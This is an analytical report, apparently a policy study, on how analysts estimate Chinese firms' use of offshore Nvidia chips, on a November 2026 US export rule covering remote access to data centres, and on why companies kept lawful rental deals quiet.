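Malaysia could reach the operators through its investment agency, which it later used to warn them against dealing with the blacklisted companies. The agency could presumably have asked them in August which of their customers were Chinese. Some would have named an intermediary, and others might have refused to answer, but Malaysia would have learned more about remote access from the replies than it could from its import records.

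## How outside analysts estimate Chinese use of offshore data centres

By late 2026, no government had published a count of the offshore chips that Chinese companies were using, so journalists, economists and research groups tried to estimate the number. They mostly counted things that leave public traces, such as buildings, electricity supplies and shipments. Their results are hard to compare, partly because information is scarce and partly because they measured different things.

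### Twenty-nine buildings out of 85

*US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a count of data centres that the New York Times published in December 2026. The newspaper used investment filings, trade records and industry research data to study 85 large data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. Companies with some Chinese ownership or Chinese customers had built at least 29 of them, or about a third.

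Faisal describes the Chinese tie as belonging to the company that built the data centre. A building might therefore count because its owner has a Chinese customer at another site, or because a Chinese fund owns a small stake in a company whose tenants are all American. A small site also counts the same as a huge one, and a Chinese customer could be renting one rack or the whole building.

The Times also looked at American investors, including hedge funds, banks and the managers of state pensions. By the end of September they had put nearly $7.5 billion into China-linked companies that build, supply or run data centres in the region. This figure measures investment in the companies, not the cost of the 29 buildings or the value of the chips inside them. A supplier on the list might do most of its business elsewhere. If the total includes shares at market prices, it has probably fallen since,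 because several listed data centre companies lost more than half their value after September.

The words "at least" matter because the reporters may have missed some ties. If all 29 ties are real and the reporters detected 80% of those that exist, the true number would be about 36 (29 divided by 0.8). If they detected only half, it would be 58. Both rates are invented for illustration, and nobody knows the real one. It cannot be below about 34%, though, because at that rate all 85 buildings would have a Chinese tie. The reporters may also have counted ties that don't exist. If five of the 29 were wrong, an 80% detection rate would give a total of 30, close to the original 29.

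The research group Epoch AI corrected for undetected cases when it estimated how many chips had been smuggled into China. Its *Diversion and resale* (2026) adds up public allegations covering nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia H100s that would match the chips' speed on 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI guessed that about 25% of smuggling comes to light, with a range of 10% to 80%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its estimate from this evidence was about 530,000, rather than the 1.2 million that dividing 300,000 by 25% would give, largely because it first discounted allegations that might be false and chips that might never have reached China. A second method, based on the number of dealers in China and how much each sells, gave about 700,000. Combining the two produced a median of 660,000 and a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

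The detection rate for smuggling is a poor guide to the rate for rentals. Epoch AI points out that catching one smuggler can expose years of earlier shipments. Investigators have no comparable reason to seize the records of a company that rents lawfully, so its older deals may never become public, although a large data centre is hard to hide.

*ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) accounted for unidentified tenants without guessing a detection rate. It estimated that 32% of operating capacity in the same four countries was linked to China, based on known owners and tenants. The share would be 63% if every unknown tenant were Chinese. This range is more useful than a single number, and it shows that analysts could not identify the tenants of nearly a third of the capacity.

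Even 63% isn't a strict upper limit, because some tenants that look known may be fronts for others, like the unnamed developer's company in Kuala Lumpur. Garcia Herrero also combined owners with tenants, so a Chinese-owned building full of American servers would count towards the 32%. That figure doesn't confirm the Times' 34% (29 of 85 buildings), because it is a share of capacity and because both figures probably depend on much the same public information about who owns and rents what.

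### Megawatts on paper

JPMorgan estimated that 3.8 gigawatts of Malaysia's data centre pipeline was tied to Chinese operators. The pipeline includes projects that developers are still building or planning, so much of that capacity does not exist yet. The Chinese share looks larger or smaller depending on which measure of Malaysia's capacity it is compared with.

*Malaysia's data center capacity set to double by end-2026*, from NewPages, gives figures from the property company JLL, while TechNode Global reports an estimate from the research firm BMI. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Ghani, gave the largest figure, which Mustaffa (2026) reports in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*.

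| Measure of Malaysian capacity | Size | JPMorgan's 3.8 gigawatts by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Operating at the end of 2025 (JLL) | 1.0 gigawatts | 3.7 times as large |
| Expected to be operating at the end of 2026 (JLL) | 2.1 gigawatts | 1.8 times as large |
| Planned or under construction (BMI) | 4.6 gigawatts | 83% |
| Planned or under construction (JLL) | 6.1 gigawatts | 62% |
| Maximum demand of 117 data centres (Johari) | 23.5 gigawatts | 16% |

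Someone could cite the last row to play down Chinese involvement, or BMI's to raise the alarm. The minister's total is about eleven times what JLL expected to be operating by the end of 2026, so most of it must be power that data centres might use one day.

A former manager of a Malaysian data centre project, whom Mustaffa does not name, explained the gap by saying that operators sign for large amounts of electricity early to lock in the price, and may profit even if they later pay a penalty for not using it. The manager said operators had reserved half of this capacity for Chinese clients. This is one person's account, but it fits the size of the gap.

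The pipeline would be a misleading measure of use, because it could plainly support far more computing power than Chinese companies had in Malaysia. Grunewald's estimate of servers' power needs implies about 1.4 kilowatts for each of Megaspeed's chips. At that rate, 3.8 gigawatts would run some 2.7 million chips. If they were all Blackwells, at roughly 2.5 H100-equivalents each, they would equal about a third of all the AI computing power that the leading chip designers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

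Some of the power will also run ordinary servers. Mustaffa's industry sources noted that Malaysian data centres handle social media and online shopping as well as AI, although TechNode Global reports that BMI links the overwhelming majority of the pipeline to AI. JPMorgan's category is based on who operates a data centre, not who uses it, so it would include a Chinese operator with American tenants and miss ByteDance's planned cluster with Aolani.

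### Where the bill goes and where the chip goes

Nvidia's accounts are far more exact than any estimate of megawatts, but chips billed to Singapore are not necessarily installed there. An American company could have its Singapore office pay for servers that a factory in Taiwan ships to Texas. According to Faisal's summary of the Times analysis, sales billed to Singapore grew more than tenfold between 2023 and 2025 and came to make up nearly a quarter of Nvidia's quarterly revenue.

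Asia Times wrote that about a fifth of Nvidia's $215.9 billion in revenue for the year to January 2026 "came from Singapore", and called it the company's second-largest market. A fifth is about $43 billion, and by the same rule of thumb for power, that much hardware would need around 1.7 gigawatts, more than all the data centres operating in Malaysia at the end of 2025 could have supplied combined. Singapore could hardly have installed that much hardware in a year, since its shortages of land and power had been pushing operators into Malaysia.

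Customs records are better evidence of where chips end up. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a database, built from customs and production data, that puts 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. But a chip's location doesn't identify its user, so these figures can't measure Chinese use of offshore chips. Epoch AI's separate database of chip owners has a similar limit because, as Epoch AI states, it "tracks ownership, not usage".

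Analysts would classify the chips in ByteDance's cluster with Oracle in Johor differently depending on the data they use. A customs database would place them in Malaysia, and an ownership database would count them as American if Oracle owns them. Only a count by user would assign them to a Chinese company.

Shipment records can also show chips going on to China. *Covert Compute*, published by C4ADS in September 2026, uses trade data to identify 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also uses Chinese government records to show that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026.

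These numbers are small because C4ADS counted only chips that the documents explicitly mention. The group wrote that its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume, and national trade figures support this. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The 50 shipments are worth less than half a percent of the difference.

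That difference is consistent with smuggling, as Epoch AI's headline puts it, but does not prove it. Two countries can record the same goods differently, for example when an importer reports where a server was made and an exporter reports only its next stop. But smuggling would also produce this pattern, because a smuggler has good reason to mislead Malaysian customs and less reason to mislead the Chinese side, where selling the chips is legal.

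Neither finding measures rentals, so C4ADS's totals are not evidence that Chinese companies rent little computing abroad. C4ADS's evidence is strong for the few shipments it covers.

### Counting the rented chips

Two analysts estimated Chinese companies' remote access to computing power in spring 2026. In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in the Chinese technology and policy newsletter ChinaTalk, Aqib Zakaria estimated that these companies had remote access to about 1.03 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. This was more than they got from any other source, including Chinese chip makers.

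Zakaria first estimated a range of possible sizes for each cluster that Chinese companies had arranged abroad. The range was narrow for INF Tech, whose chip count was public, and wide for ByteDance's cluster in Johor, the largest source of uncertainty. Zakaria then added ranges for American, European and other Asian data centres, based on tender documents and press reports, and a multiplier for undiscovered access. Like Epoch AI, Zakaria used Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly drew random values from these ranges and combined them into a total.

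The method combines guesses sensibly but cannot make them more accurate. The multiplier is a detection rate in another form, and there is little evidence on which to base it. Zakaria openly acknowledged how much a single news story could change such a model's estimate. The ChinaTalk estimate of chips smuggled in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after news broke of an alleged scheme involving executives of the server maker Supermicro.

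In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) estimated lower and upper bounds for the US computing power that China rents. The lower bound, 670,000 H100-equivalents, came from rentals reported by journalists or disclosed in company statements. For the upper bound, King started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that do not rent out chips left 16 million, subtracting the computing power that American AI developers had reserved left 11 million, and further exclusions left about 9 million.

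The upper bound counts all the chips available to rent, including those used by banks, universities and thousands of other customers. King thought the true figure was probably near the lower bound if the press reports were accurate. But the lower bound is reliable only if the reported chips existed and Chinese companies were using them.

The publicly reported cases show why that is a real problem. INF Tech's chips, the unnamed developer's in Malaysia, ByteDance's with Aolani, Tencent's with Datasection and Oracle, and everything Megaspeed imported add up to about 290,000 chips, equivalent to between 290,000 and 730,000 H100s, depending on how many are Blackwells. But some of these chips were late or still only planned, and nobody has fully accounted for Megaspeed's. A count of contracts would include them all, but the number of chips in use by Chinese customers on a given day would be much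 lower, though it might also include unreported rentals.

Analysts can also count Megaspeed's chips twice, once as smuggled and once as rented. The 50,000 chips missing from Nvidia's count make up about 111,000 of the H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list of smuggling allegations, or nearly 40% of the list. If those chips were in Malaysia serving Alibaba, they should be counted as rented instead. Analysts can safely add a smuggling estimate to a rental estimate only after checking for such overlaps.

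ChinaTalk also asked the four major American cloud companies directly what share of their computing power served Chinese firms, but none would say. According to King, providers that track the figure apparently do not share it with the US government either.

### What this does to China's total

ChinaTalk put China's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Roughly 1.8 million of these were in China, including legal imports, smuggled chips and Chinese-made ones. In the table, that part stays constant and only the estimate of rented chips changes.

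| Estimate of rented chips | H100-equivalents rented | China's total | Rented share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, low | 0.6 million | 2.4 million | 25% |
| King, floor | 0.67 million | 2.5 million | 27% |
| ChinaTalk, median | 1.03 million | 2.8 million | 36% |
| ChinaTalk, high | 1.8 million | 3.6 million | 50% |
| King, ceiling | 9 million | 10.8 million | 83% |

Excluding King's upper bound, rented chips made up between a quarter and a half of the total. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, gave slightly lower figures. It estimated that computing power rented abroad would make up 23% of China's total in 2026 and perhaps 32% in 2027, according to Garcia Herrero.

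Estimates of computing power inside China are uncertain too. King wrote that renting could be raising China's computing power by more than 60%. Adding 670,000 to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million would be an increase of only 37%, so King must have started from a smaller domestic total. The Federal Reserve (2026) labelled the Chinese data in one of its charts as lower-bound estimates because coverage was limited and the country's computing infrastructure was opaque.

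Nick Corvino checked ChinaTalk's total by estimating how much computing power Chinese companies would need to train and run their models. He also arrived at about 2.8 million, and the two analysts had not compared figures beforehand. Corvino wrote in ChinaTalk that his method involved more guesswork and that both estimates could be "wrong in ways that happen to equalize". The match makes the total slightly more credible, but an estimate of what Chinese companies need cannot show how much of that computing power they rent abroad.

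People who use these numbers to judge export controls often have different goals for the controls. King thought the controls on buying chips appeared to be working overall, because Chinese companies would own less than 5% as much computing power as American ones in 2026. Zakaria wrote in ChinaTalk that remote access was "effectively rendering export controls on such chips impotent". Both can be right, since King's figure covers chips that Chinese companies own and Zakaria was writing about chips they can use.

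Zakaria weakened the point by adding that long-distance delays probably made the rented chips unsuitable for large-scale training. This seems wrong, because during training the chips mostly exchange data with one another inside the cluster, so it matters little whether the engineer is in Johor or Beijing. Alibaba and ByteDance have reportedly trained leading models on such chips. A reader's comment on the article more plausibly suggested that Chinese limits on sending user data abroad were a bigger obstacle.

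Access to Nvidia chips probably matters most for training. Epoch AI's best guess, in *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings*, was that Chinese developers often run finished models on domestic chips but rarely use them for the main training of large models. A national total hides this difference because it counts a Huawei chip used to answer customers' questions as equal to a fraction of an Nvidia Blackwell chip in a training cluster.

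Even with ChinaTalk's high figure for rentals, China would have less than a fifth of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide, so Chinese companies were still far behind American ones in total computing power. But a developer does not need a large national total to train one powerful model. ByteDance's planned 36,000 chips could perform 10^26 operations in about a week if they ran constantly at full speed. In practice it would take longer, but that cluster would be less than a tenth of ChinaTalk's median estimate of rented computing power. Whether the true figure for rentals was 600,000 or 1.8 million, Chinese companies had enough computing power abroad to train models above the size that BIS had treated as the most advanced.

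The estimates are much less useful for judging how well the controls have worked. That requires knowing what Chinese companies would have bought without the controls, which cannot be determined by counting existing chips. It also requires knowing whether renting replaced smuggling and purchases from Huawei or added to them.

The uncertainty also weakens a common argument for leaving rentals alone. Writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Tan suggested that unregulated cloud access might be useful to Washington because it showed what Chinese companies were doing and gave the government leverage for later. Washington did have leverage, since Chinese companies depended on chips that American rules could reach, but it probably knew much less about their activities than this argument assumes, at least outside the intelligence agencies. In August 2026, BIS was still listing the countries involved,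 and public estimates could not establish whether cutting off the rentals would deprive Chinese companies of a quarter of their computing power or half.

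## The November 2026 rule on who a data centre's customers are

The November 2026 rule made the identity of an independent operator's Chinese tenants a licensing matter. It runs to 132 pages (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). BIS issued it as an interim final rule, so it took effect at once, with public comment open until 19 January 2027.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule but did not write it. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency credited the Treasury Department and the National Security Council and said it was acting at their direction. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Stan (2026) in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written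 by BIS".

### How section 744.24 works

The main change is a new section of the export regulations, 744.24. A company now needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to any data centre in the world if it knows the data centre will provide a significant amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China. The same applies if the customer's ultimate parent is headquartered there. The rule treats Macau and the other countries under US arms embargo the same way as China. BIS will review applications case by case, so it could approve some rentals.

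The headquarters test dates from November 2023 (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). It used to apply only to companies that received chips, but now also applies to customers who never receive one. Under section 744.24 a data centre's location makes no difference, so one in Norway is covered if enough of its capacity goes to Alibaba. Johnson wrongly describes the rule as covering data centres in embargoed countries.

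"Knowledge" in the export regulations includes being aware that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when a company deliberately avoids the facts. A server maker plainly has knowledge if the operator mentions that a Beijing AI company has reserved the whole building. A server maker probably also has it if it ships 5,000 chips to an operator with no other obvious customers and deliberately doesn't ask who the chips are for. BIS expects exporters and data centres to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control.

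The rule applies to direct and indirect access, and to computing power supplied "to or for" a Chinese company. It seems to cover arrangements like Datasection's with Tencent, which reportedly went through NowNaw. An operator that knows who the real customer is can no longer rely on the name on the contract.

Section 744.24 also covers changes after delivery. Suppose a Malaysian operator buys chips to serve local banks and a year later gives the capacity to a Chinese developer. The operator then needs a licence, because the export regulations treat a change in an item's use or user within a country as a transfer, even if the item doesn't move. Morrison Foerster notes that the requirement applies even to someone who took no part in the original sale. It also applies to chips built into a foreign server. US export rules often exempt foreign-made goods with only a small share of American content,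 but BIS allows no such exemption here.

Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". New shipments needed licences from 19 November, except for some goods already on their way, which had 30 days. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, mistook the 90 days for a delay to the whole rule.

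BIS made an exception for commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which product or video a user sees next, because it does not think they pose the same threat. Whether a rental is legal therefore depends on what the chips are used for as well as who rents them. ByteDance recommends videos and trains large models, and can use the same Blackwell chips for both. An operator relying on the exception would have to know which job was running, and would mostly depend on ByteDance for that information.

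### The threshold in chips

BIS defines a significant amount as more than 12,000,000 in aggregate total processing performance (TPP), which is about 758 Nvidia H100 chips. Nvidia's specifications give the H100 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, not counting a shortcut that skips zeros, and multiplying that by 8 bits gives a TPP of 15,832 per chip. Perkins Coie's explanation of the AI Diffusion Rule equated 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, a ratio that puts the new threshold at about 760 chips.

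| Chip | 8-bit operations per second | TPP | Chips needed to pass 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 trillion | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 4,500 trillion | 36,000 | 334 |
| GB200, in a rack of 72 | 5,000 trillion | 40,000 | 301 |

The number is lower still for the newer B300. BIS uses the highest TPP a chip reaches at any bit length, and the B300 is especially fast at 4-bit operations, so a little over 200 would probably be enough.

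INF Tech had 32 racks of GB200s in Jakarta. Each rack has 2.88 million TPP, so five would have passed the threshold, and all 32 together had nearly eight times the threshold amount. Tencent's planned 5,000 B200s in Osaka had fifteen times that amount. A start-up renting sixty H100s for a weekend would be far below the threshold.

A customer just under the limit could perform about 1.5 × 10^18 8-bit operations per second. At that speed, it would take more than two years of constant running to reach 10^26 operations, the level BIS once used to identify the most advanced models. The limit therefore stops a developer from training such a model in one data centre within a useful time. The developer would still have ample computing power to run experiments, adapt existing models and answer customers' questions.

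TPP measures how fast the chips are, not how long they run. On its face, then, the rule covers a customer that rents 800 H100s for a weekend but not one that rents 700 for five years, though the second gets about 800 times as much computing.

An operator cannot avoid the threshold simply by spreading a cluster over several buildings, because BIS counts "linked data centers" together. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system. The law firm suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest.

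The limit may apply to an operator's Chinese customers combined rather than to each one separately. BIS refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and in another to "companies". If customers are counted together, ten unrelated Chinese start-ups renting 80 H100s each would put their operator over the limit, and the start-ups would have no way of knowing.

### Licences for five countries

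BIS now also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. It considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal, and the Commerce Secretary can add others. Chips going to companies headquartered in the US are exempt if the parties report them, and Stan says they must do so monthly.

This exemption applies only to the five-country requirement, not to section 744.24. An American cloud company doesn't need a licence merely because its data centre is in Johor, but Oracle would apparently still need one for new chips there if it intended to rent them to ByteDance.

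BIS may learn more from this part of the rule than from section 744.24. A Malaysian operator now has to appear in a licence application before it receives any advanced chips, even if it says all its customers are Malaysian. When somebody applies to ship H200s to a cloud company in China, BIS already asks for a list of certain remote users, including Chinese ones. It could ask applicants in Malaysia for the same. BIS will learn of an operator in Japan or Australia only if somebody decides that Chinese customers have passed the threshold.

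BIS also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule in the same rule, including its controls on model weights. A Chinese developer that gets access to enough chips abroad can therefore take the finished model home without facing those controls.

### What companies must find out

| Fact | Who has to find it out | When BIS learns it | How it could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters | Operator and exporter | From a licence application, or when it asks | Local directors and an offshore owner |
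| How much computing power Chinese customers get | Operator and exporter | From an application, if the total is over the threshold | Separate contracts at unconnected sites |
| Whether the chips run a recommender system | Whoever relies on the exception | Perhaps never | The customer changes the work later |
| Who uses the chips after a change of customer | Operator | If the operator applies | A customer quietly sublets its capacity |
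| Who is buying chips in the five countries | Exporter | From an application, or a report on an American buyer | The buyer is acting for somebody else |

A company will apply to BIS under section 744.24 only if it has concluded that it needs to, so an operator that believes its tenant is Malaysian will not apply.

The unnamed Chinese developer's company in Kuala Lumpur might still satisfy a server maker's auditors, but the data centre that suggested setting it up would now need a licence for that many chips. If it hid the tenant from its suppliers, it would be hiding a violation. The suppliers might escape blame if they had asked sensible questions and received false answers.

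A customer could also deceive the operator, but deception gets harder as the deal gets bigger. Anybody can register a company, but one with no history and a few thousand dollars in capital has trouble explaining why it wants 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips.

Garekar writes that data centres in Singapore will have to audit their clients' ownership to check that the clients are not shell companies controlled from China. An audit can trace a chain of shareholders if the records are accurate, but it is less good at establishing where a company is really run from. If a Chinese developer moved its headquarters to Singapore, the data centre operator would have to decide whether the managers had moved too. Nvidia's compliance team examined Megaspeed's shareholders when it faced much the same question about that company.

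### Were the older rentals legal?

Morrison Foerster considers BIS's assertions about older rentals contestable. An argument for them might start from the agency's description of section 744.24 as "a logical extension of existing controls". BIS says that exporters already needed a licence to send advanced chips "for" Chinese-headquartered entities. If a Malaysian operator ordered a cluster solely for one Chinese tenant, BIS could argue that the chips were always for the tenant, whoever owned them.

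This is a weak argument against ordinary rentals. It conflicts with BIS's opinions of 2009 and 2014, and Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that nothing before this rule barred data centres from providing remote access. In May 2025 BIS warned suppliers about tenants with military or weapons uses. That warning would have been odd if every large Chinese tenant already needed a licence. BIS also calls the restrictions "new". The argument is stronger where the tenant paid for the machines and perhaps controlled them, as Alibaba may have done at Megaspeed.

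The dispute could affect how much BIS finds out. An operator that applies before 17 February has to describe its existing Chinese business to an agency that may think the business was illegal. A cautious lawyer might advise dropping the tenant and not applying, and BIS would then get no record of the rental.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Some members of Congress doubt that BIS has the power to regulate cloud services. Republican Senator Dave McCormick, quoted by Asia Times, said that when bad actors train models on American chips remotely, BIS "has no authority to require a license". His remedy is the Remote Access Security Act. The House passed the revised version on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (by 369 votes to 22, according to Asia Times). In early September it still needed Senate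 approval and the president's signature, and by early December there was no sign of a Senate vote.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, takes a milder view in its paper *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*. It says existing controls "do not clearly reach" rented computing power and that the act would settle whether they do, but it considers the Senate version's definition of cloud infrastructure too narrow.

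The doubt affects some parts of the rule more than others. BIS has long made licences for goods depend on what the buyer will do with them, so its position is strong when it stops new servers going to an operator with Chinese tenants. Its position is weaker when the chips are already installed and a new customer starts using them, because it has to treat the change of customer as a transfer of the chips. It is weakest with services that began before the rule, where neither the chips nor the customer has changed. This may be why BIS threatened those operators with "future export restrictions" and did not mention fines.

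The threat could work even if the legal theory is wrong, because an operator that wins in court could still be unable to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips. It may also have difficulty getting to court, since the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export controls from the usual statute for challenging federal rules. Johnson notes that Commerce relied on the same act to skip advance notice and comment.

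Unlike the November 2026 rule, the Remote Access Security Act would also cover renting computing power inside the United States, where no export takes place. Tan warned in a May 2026 paper for the Carnegie Endowment that restricting only foreign rentals would encourage Chinese firms to consider American data centres.

BIS had already tried to identify the customers of American clouds in January 2024, when it proposed a know-your-customer rule modelled on what banks do. American cloud providers and their foreign resellers would have had to verify their foreign customers' identities and report any that trained a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks. The proposal relied on the president's emergency powers, so it did not depend on whether renting counts as an export. Rhodium Group's *Shut Out* described such measures as "a work in progress", and BIS does not appear to have finished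 this one. The rule would have produced useful records on Google's and Microsoft's Chinese customers, but it would not have covered a Malaysian operator selling its own capacity.

A weaker successor is before Congress. Prokerala's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) reports that two members of the House introduced a Cloud Security Act in June 2026, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. The department would receive no report if a provider suspected nothing or kept quiet to avoid losing a customer.

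### The first weeks

A week after the rule took effect, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to *Nvidia Stops Shipping AI Servers To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), an AFP story based on a Financial Times report. Dell and Supermicro passed the message on to customers. *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments to Four Southeast Asian Countries* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the newspaper had three sources, that Nvidia declined to comment and that it was unclear whether the halt was temporary.

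The halt probably had more to do with paperwork than with Chinese tenants. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nvidia pauses server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026) reports that one executive told the Financial Times there was no guidance on how to apply for a licence. A Thai bank with no Chinese connections would need a licence as much as a cloud company renting to ByteDance, and neither could receive servers while nobody knew how to get one. The article adds that the region's projects and the loans behind them were at risk.

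Reuters reported in December 2025, before the rule, that Nvidia had also built optional software for its customers that estimates a chip's location from the time it takes to exchange messages with Nvidia's servers. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a server in Singapore would wait at least 26 milliseconds or so for a reply from a chip in Shenzhen. A reply after 5 milliseconds would prove that the chip was much closer.

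This could help against smuggling if operators had to install it. As introduced, the Chip Security Act, which a House committee passed in March 2026, would have required some form of location check. But a location check doesn't identify tenants, so a chip located in Johor and rented to Alibaba would pass.

Operators with Chinese tenants now have good reason to look for non-Chinese ones. An operator that replaces its Chinese tenants avoids section 744.24, though in the five countries it still needs a licence for new chips. It may also have to cut its prices if neighbouring operators are all looking for American and Japanese customers at once. So far there is better evidence of a Chinese customer leaving than of an operator replacing one, since Moonshot dropped its $150 million deal in Indonesia.

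Singapore's government responded within hours. In a joint statement quoted by Garekar, two ministries said they were studying the measure, talking to affected companies and to Washington, and exploring "trusted access for Singapore companies". They added that Singapore did not condone companies using their association with the country to get around other countries' export controls. Malaysia told data centres not to serve the seven companies that BIS blacklisted on 23 November, a much narrower step than asking operators for a list of their Chinese customers.

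Washington may push for such lists. BIS said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions or tougher chip licensing. But it will need the host governments' help to learn who is behind a local company, and relations are not especially good. According to Garekar, Singapore's home affairs ministry has complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI did little to help with its investigations into server sales, despite repeated requests.

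### Better records or better disguises

The main reason to expect the rule to improve visibility is that more people now have to ask about a data centre's tenants. A server maker and an operator both risk a violation if they misidentify the tenant, and a bank lending against the servers has to consider whether the tenant will still be allowed to use them in a year. BIS can later demand the names in their files, even where nobody applied for a licence. Existing operators' applications could also give BIS much of the list it was trying to compile in August.

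But the rule also gives Chinese companies a reason to hide, even if they had little to hide before. They could rent smaller amounts of computing at more sites, or put more companies between themselves and the operator.

Some deals could stay under the threshold by using smaller sites. INF Tech's 32 racks could go into eight unconnected data centres, with four racks in each, just under the limit. That would be enough for running finished models, but training one large model across the eight sites would require connecting them, and they would then probably count as linked. The rule is weak here because the customer might arrange the connections itself, between sites belonging to different operators who didn't know about the other sites. Moonshot reportedly trained Kimi K3 on connected servers in several data centres, so the engineering is possible.

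Splitting a rental across sites would hardly work for the biggest customers. ByteDance would need 125 separate sites for its 500 racks in Malaysia. A deeper ownership chain would work better, but an operator or lender would still have a fair idea who was behind an order for 36,000 Blackwells, because few companies in the world have any use for that many. The rule is therefore likely to make the largest rentals easier for BIS to see and the small ones harder, which is a reasonable trade-off if the aim is to limit the training of advanced models.

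The simplest way around the rule for a large customer is to rent in the United States. That might even leave Washington better informed, given the advantage that Tan said US intelligence has at home. But Chinese firms would then be able to use Blackwell chips, and BIS would still have no right to a list of those firms from the cloud companies.

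## Why firms stay silent about lawful deals: the cases compared

None of the Chinese companies in these cases has publicly explained why it kept an offshore deal quiet. Tencent came closest when it called its cloud rentals "transparent and legal". The evidence on motives therefore comes from corporate documents, people who spoke to reporters, and what the companies did.

| Case | Hidden party | Hidden from | Arrangement | What exposed it |
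|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed developer, Malaysia | The developer | Server suppliers and the public | A Kuala Lumpur company with Malaysian directors | People involved, then the company registry |
| INF Tech, Indonesia | INF Tech | The public | No announcement | Reporters who traced the chips, and unnamed sources |
| Alibaba and Megaspeed | Alibaba, and whoever really ran Megaspeed | The public, and perhaps exporters | Apex on one side, a shell company on the other | Company filings, trade records, leaked documents and a US investigation |
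| ByteDance, Malaysia | ByteDance | The public | An outside operator, Aolani | Unnamed sources |
| Tencent and Datasection | Tencent | Datasection's investors | A confidentiality agreement and an intermediary, NowNaw | Datasection's own notices, then unnamed sources |
| Tencent and Oracle | Tencent | The public | No announcement | Unnamed sources |

Nobody has shown that any of these customers deceived its operator, and the Malaysian data centre itself proposed the disguise. *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips*, in The Next Web, reported that the companies that buy the chips rarely name their Chinese clients. Most of these renters did little more than stay silent. The Kuala Lumpur company is the only arrangement here that people involved have said was meant to reduce scrutiny.

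There are six plausible explanations for the silence, and they predict somewhat different behaviour.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence that it was a motive |
|---|---|---|
| Fear that publicity will bring new rules | Companies talk more freely once the rules arrive | Unnamed sources on the fear, inference on the silence |
| Fear of a US list | Companies keep their names off contracts and machines | Documents on the threat, inference on the silence |
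| Protecting suppliers, operators and lenders | Names disappear from the papers these firms read | Unnamed sources, with a registry document in one case |
| Pressure from Beijing to prefer domestic chips | Companies hide Nvidia chips from Chinese officials | Unnamed sources on the pressure, inference on the silence |
| Commercial confidentiality | Operators withhold other customers' names too | Documents |
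| Something unlawful | False records or missing machines | Documents on Megaspeed's oddities, unnamed sources on smuggling |

### Fear of Washington

Chinese companies expected new rules. Reuters reported on 12 November 2026 that they were trying to reserve Nvidia chips abroad before Washington could stop them (*Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*, AsiaOne, 2026). A major Chinese cloud provider had discussed locking in capacity, other companies had contacted data centre operators, and smaller AI developers were considering the same. The companies worried that a scandal over Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, might help the Remote Access Security Act pass the Senate. The New York Times had reported that US authorities considered her a Chinese intelligence asset, which China denies.

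They were right to hurry, though the restrictions came from BIS, not the Senate. BIS announced its rule four days after the Reuters story.

All of this comes from three unnamed people, and it is better evidence of haste than of a reason for secrecy. A company that expects a ban has good reason to sign contracts quickly, whether or not it hides them. The three people declined to name the cloud provider because the matter was sensitive, but they did not say that companies had kept earlier deals quiet to avoid new rules. Two of them also said that traders in smuggled chips had started stockpiling for fear of a crackdown, so lawful renters and smugglers reacted to the news similarly.

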